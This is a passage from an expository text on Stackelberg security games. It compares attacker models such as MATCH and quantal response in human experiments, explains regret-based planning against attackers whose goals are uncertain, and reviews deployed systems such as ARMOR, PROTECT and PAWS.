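Here $U_D$ and $U_A$ are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs. When the attacker makes a mistake, the rule limits the defender's loss to $\beta$ times the attacker's loss, so a mistake that barely lowers his payoff can lower hers only slightly. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and a very large $\beta$ gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

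In the two-target case, the defender covers target 1 a third of the time when $\beta=10$. She gets 3.33 if the attacker never errs and 3.10 if he follows quantal response with $\lambda=5$, nearly as much as the 3.19 she could get by knowing $\lambda$. With $\beta=1$, coverage would drop to 8% and her payoff to less than 1, because her payoffs are ten times as large as his. A planner should therefore consider the units of both players' payoffs when choosing $\beta$. In a zero-sum game, the defender does not need the rule, because any mistake that hurts the attacker helps her.

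Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal-response planning in experiments where 363 people played 8,823 games. Of 100 new payoff tables, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on six. The players' choices were inconsistent with the quantal-response predictions on 83 of the 100.

A poor estimate of $\lambda$ could have caused this, so Pita and colleagues took 15 of the tables where MATCH had won and fitted $\lambda$ separately to each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With new players, MATCH still won in eight of the tables and neither method won in the other seven. This was a hard test for quantal response because it had lost in all 15 tables before, but the wide range of estimates suggests that a defender cannot safely use a $\lambda$ estimated at one site for another.

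Nguyen and colleagues then showed that a better model of the attacker could beat MATCH. Planning with the weighted sum did significantly better in 13 of 22 payoff tables and worse in one. Some of this advantage arose because MATCH had not been tuned. When they gave MATCH the same weighted sum and a carefully chosen $\beta$, their method did significantly better in only five tables and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 14.

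They also tested 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. In all 22 tables, the weighted-sum plan had a higher average against these experts than the plan for an attacker who never errs, and the difference was significant in 19. It beat MATCH in six tables and lost to it in three. The fitted $\lambda$ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. Under these fits, an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose a target as one worth a point less, and an online worker was about 2.2 times as likely.

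The defender may therefore do better with data on her actual opponents. In games with 24 targets and nine guards, the weights from the smaller games beat MATCH in eight tables and lost in three. Nguyen and colleagues then refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger games, and the new weights beat MATCH in 11 tables and lost in one.

Players in these experiments saw the exact coverage and payoffs and had only small sums at stake. A real attacker must estimate the coverage and payoffs and may spend months planning, so he could be less accurate or more careful than the players. The values of $\lambda$ from these experiments are therefore weak evidence about real attackers. The evidence that relying on a tie is dangerous is stronger, because the danger follows from the payoffs as well as from the experiments.

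### One full guard or many partial ones

The formula $v_i(1-d_ic_i)$ gives the same value for a perfect sensor that is present a quarter of the time and a permanent sensor that catches a quarter of attacks, but people may judge the two differently. Ridinger, John and colleagues (2016), in *Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game*, asked subjects to decide whether to attack targets under two schemes with the same expected payoff. The defender either fully guarded a single target chosen at random or guarded every target imperfectly.

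The choice of scheme made no difference when subjects faced only one. When both were available, subjects preferred the fixed scheme, apparently the one with a partial guard on every target, and differences in their beliefs did not explain this. A defender who uses weak permanent sensors in one wing and a good movable sensor in another may therefore see attacks shift between the wings even if she has equalised the expected payoffs. If she uses the same scheme everywhere, the experiment provides no reason to prefer either scheme.

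### Not knowing what the attacker wants

An attacker who makes no mistakes can also surprise the defender, because he wants something she did not expect. *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, by Jain, An and Tambe, gives an example with two types of attacker. Type 1 has the payoffs from the two-target case. The payoffs against type 2 are as follows.

| | Defender, if covering | Defender, if not | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if not |
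|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 5 | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 4 | −5 | −1 | 2 |

The defender covers target 1 with probability $c$ and target 2 otherwise. Type 1 attacks target 1 if $c$ is below 1/2, while type 2 attacks it only if $c$ is below 1/3. Between those values the types attack different targets. The defender then gets $10c$ from type 1 and $4-9c$ from type 2, so raising $c$ helps against type 1 but hurts against type 2.

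If she knows how likely each type is, she can maximise her average payoff by choosing $c=1/2$ when the chance of type 1 is above 9/19, or about 47%, and $c=1/3$ when it is lower. If she cannot estimate the odds, she can maximise her payoff against the worse type or minimise her largest regret. Regret is the difference between her payoff and what she could have got by knowing the type. Knowing the type would give her a payoff of 5 against type 1 and 1 against type 2.

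| Plan | Coverage of target 1 | Payoff against type 1 | Payoff against type 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best average if types are equally likely** | 50% | 5.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| **Best worst case** | 33% | 3.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| **Smallest regret** | 42% | 4.21 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Each of the first two plans leaves one attacker type indifferent between the targets and depends on him breaking the tie in the defender's favour. Under the third, both types have a clear preference, so a small error in the defender's estimate of their payoffs would not change what they do.

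Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, apply regret to fixed sensors. Let $V_i(x)$ be the most that attacker type $i$ can expect against placement $x$, and let $x_i$ be the best placement against that type. In the zero-sum version, the defender solves

$$\min_x\max_i\,\bigl[V_i(x)-V_i(x_i)\bigr].$$

The experiment used an eight-by-eight grid with three prizes. One type of attacker valued cash at 15 and gold and diamonds at 12 each, while the other valued cash at 12 and gold and diamonds at 15 each. Both types could slip sideways as they moved, and the attack ended if they reached a cell with a sensor. The table gives the attackers' expected gains when the defender has two sensors.

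| Placement | Type 1 | Type 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best against type 1** | 5.96 | 7.45 | 0.89 |
| **Best against type 2** | 7.45 | 6.56 | 1.49 |
| **Smallest regret** | 6.12 | 7.04 | 0.48 |

The compromise uses one sensor position from each of the other two placements. Against either type of attacker, it does nearly as well as the best placement for that type, and here it also has the best worst case of the three.

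A defender can have a small regret and still be poorly protected. In this example, the smallest achievable regret rose from 0.22 with one sensor to 0.77 with three, even though the attackers gained less. Regret was low with one sensor because one sensor protects so little that knowing the attacker's type hardly helps. With four sensors the defender could block every route, so her regret was zero. Ma and colleagues solved the zero-sum cases in less than a second, but those in which the two sides valued the prizes differently took between 77 seconds and three hours.

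The defender may know only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. He might then attack any target that is his best option for some values in those ranges, and she can plan for the one that would hurt her most. In the earlier variant of the three-target example, where the attacker loses 5 if caught, the defender can limit his expected payoff from the first two targets to 1.35, so he attacks the third, which is worth 2 to both of them.

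If she knows that its value to him is between 1.5 and 2.5, she can still count on losing only 2. If it could be as low as 1, he may go back to the other two targets. She should then shift a little coverage from the second target to the first, so that he would choose the second, and prepare for a loss of about 3.5.

### When worst-case planning is too pessimistic

In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium mixture guarantees its expected result against every attacker who cannot see which placement was drawn. Few attackers know the probability of each placement and never err, so planning for one who does can seem too pessimistic, but the guarantee holds whether or not the attacker is that capable.

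The reply does not show that the mixture is the best plan against a less capable attacker. For example, if the defender has good evidence that the attacker always goes for the most valuable target, a fixed sensor there would stop him every time, and she gives up much of that protection by choosing the mixture for its guarantee.

The reply is weaker still when the attacker's gains are not exactly the defender's losses. The defender can still use a maximin plan to make her worst result as good as possible, but she may give up a lot by doing so, as happened in the experiments. The strong Stackelberg plan gives her a better result if the attacker behaves as the model assumes, but its worst case is worse. MATCH and quantal-response planning are compromises between the two.

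The guarantee also depends on the defender having valued her own losses correctly, the sensors working as well as she thinks, and the attacker striking only once. Assuming the cleverest possible attacker does not ensure any of these, so a worst-case plan can still be too optimistic.

### Deployments at airports, ports and wildlife reserves

The best-known uses of security games allocate patrols and checkpoints more often than sensors. The coverage calculations also apply to a movable sensor if someone can respond to its reports, but a visible police patrol may also deter people in ways that a small detector does not.

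ARMOR, the checkpoint scheduler that plans against several types of attacker, has also scheduled dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. Tambe and colleagues explain that the airport has eight terminals with different risks and too few units to cover them all. Police can overrule the program, for example by requiring a checkpoint when the state's governor is flying. Such orders can make the schedule much worse, and the people giving them may not know by how much.

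Years of use suggest that the police find ARMOR practical, but do not show how many attacks it has prevented. The natural comparison is with schedules made by hand, which tend to be predictable. Even if a program's schedules are less predictable, people may not know whether an attacker noticed.

PROTECT schedules US Coast Guard patrols. It has operated in Boston since April 2011 and later began operating in New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Unlike ARMOR, it uses quantal response to model the attacker. The experiments support allowing for attackers' mistakes, but there is no large record of attacks on ports from which to estimate $\lambda$.

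The evaluation compared the program's schedules with schedules made by people, and used a team of mock attackers to assess the port from an adversary's point of view. Both tests are more informative than a simulation that assumes the model is correct, but neither measures how many real attackers the patrols deterred. The first measures the schedule, and the second measures the judgement of people pretending to be attackers.

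Judging a schedule by counting attacks would take a very long time. Suppose a port faces an average of one attempted attack every ten years, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without any attempts is 37% under the old schedule and 61% under the new one, so a decade without attempts would be only weak evidence that the new schedule worked. Attackers might also have moved to another port, which would look like success to a planner who watched only her own port.

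PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where poachers will strike and plans ranger patrols. An and Tambe expect poachers to plan less carefully than terrorists, since failure has milder consequences for them. This makes data on their behaviour more necessary. Such data is also more plentiful, because poaching happens often enough for rangers to learn from past attacks, update their plan and try again.

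Rangers mostly record the poaching they find, and they find more where they patrol more. Suppose patrols find 60% of snares instead of 30%, and poachers respond by setting 60 snares instead of 100. The rangers' count rises from 30 to 36, although poaching has fallen by 40%. A fair test would need a measure that does not depend on what the patrols find, such as animal numbers or separate surveys of the same areas under each patrol schedule.

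An and Tambe also describe a trial against theft and other opportunistic crime on the Los Angeles Metro. Two teams of two officers patrolled 14 stations on two days, for two hours each day. The program often sent them to the two stations with the most recorded crime, and also to neighbouring stations where offenders might go to avoid the patrols. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. The trial had no similar patrols on an ordinary schedule to compare with, so these numbers show that officers could follow the plan but not that it reduced crime.

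Fare evasion is easier to study because it happens every day and affects revenue. The Los Angeles system had about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. The sheriff's department tested randomised ticket inspections there and measured the revenue recovered. During the tests, lost travellers and arrests often interrupted the officers, so they could not keep to the schedule and the actual coverage differed from the plan. The researchers then put the schedules on smartphones that calculated a new route after each interruption.
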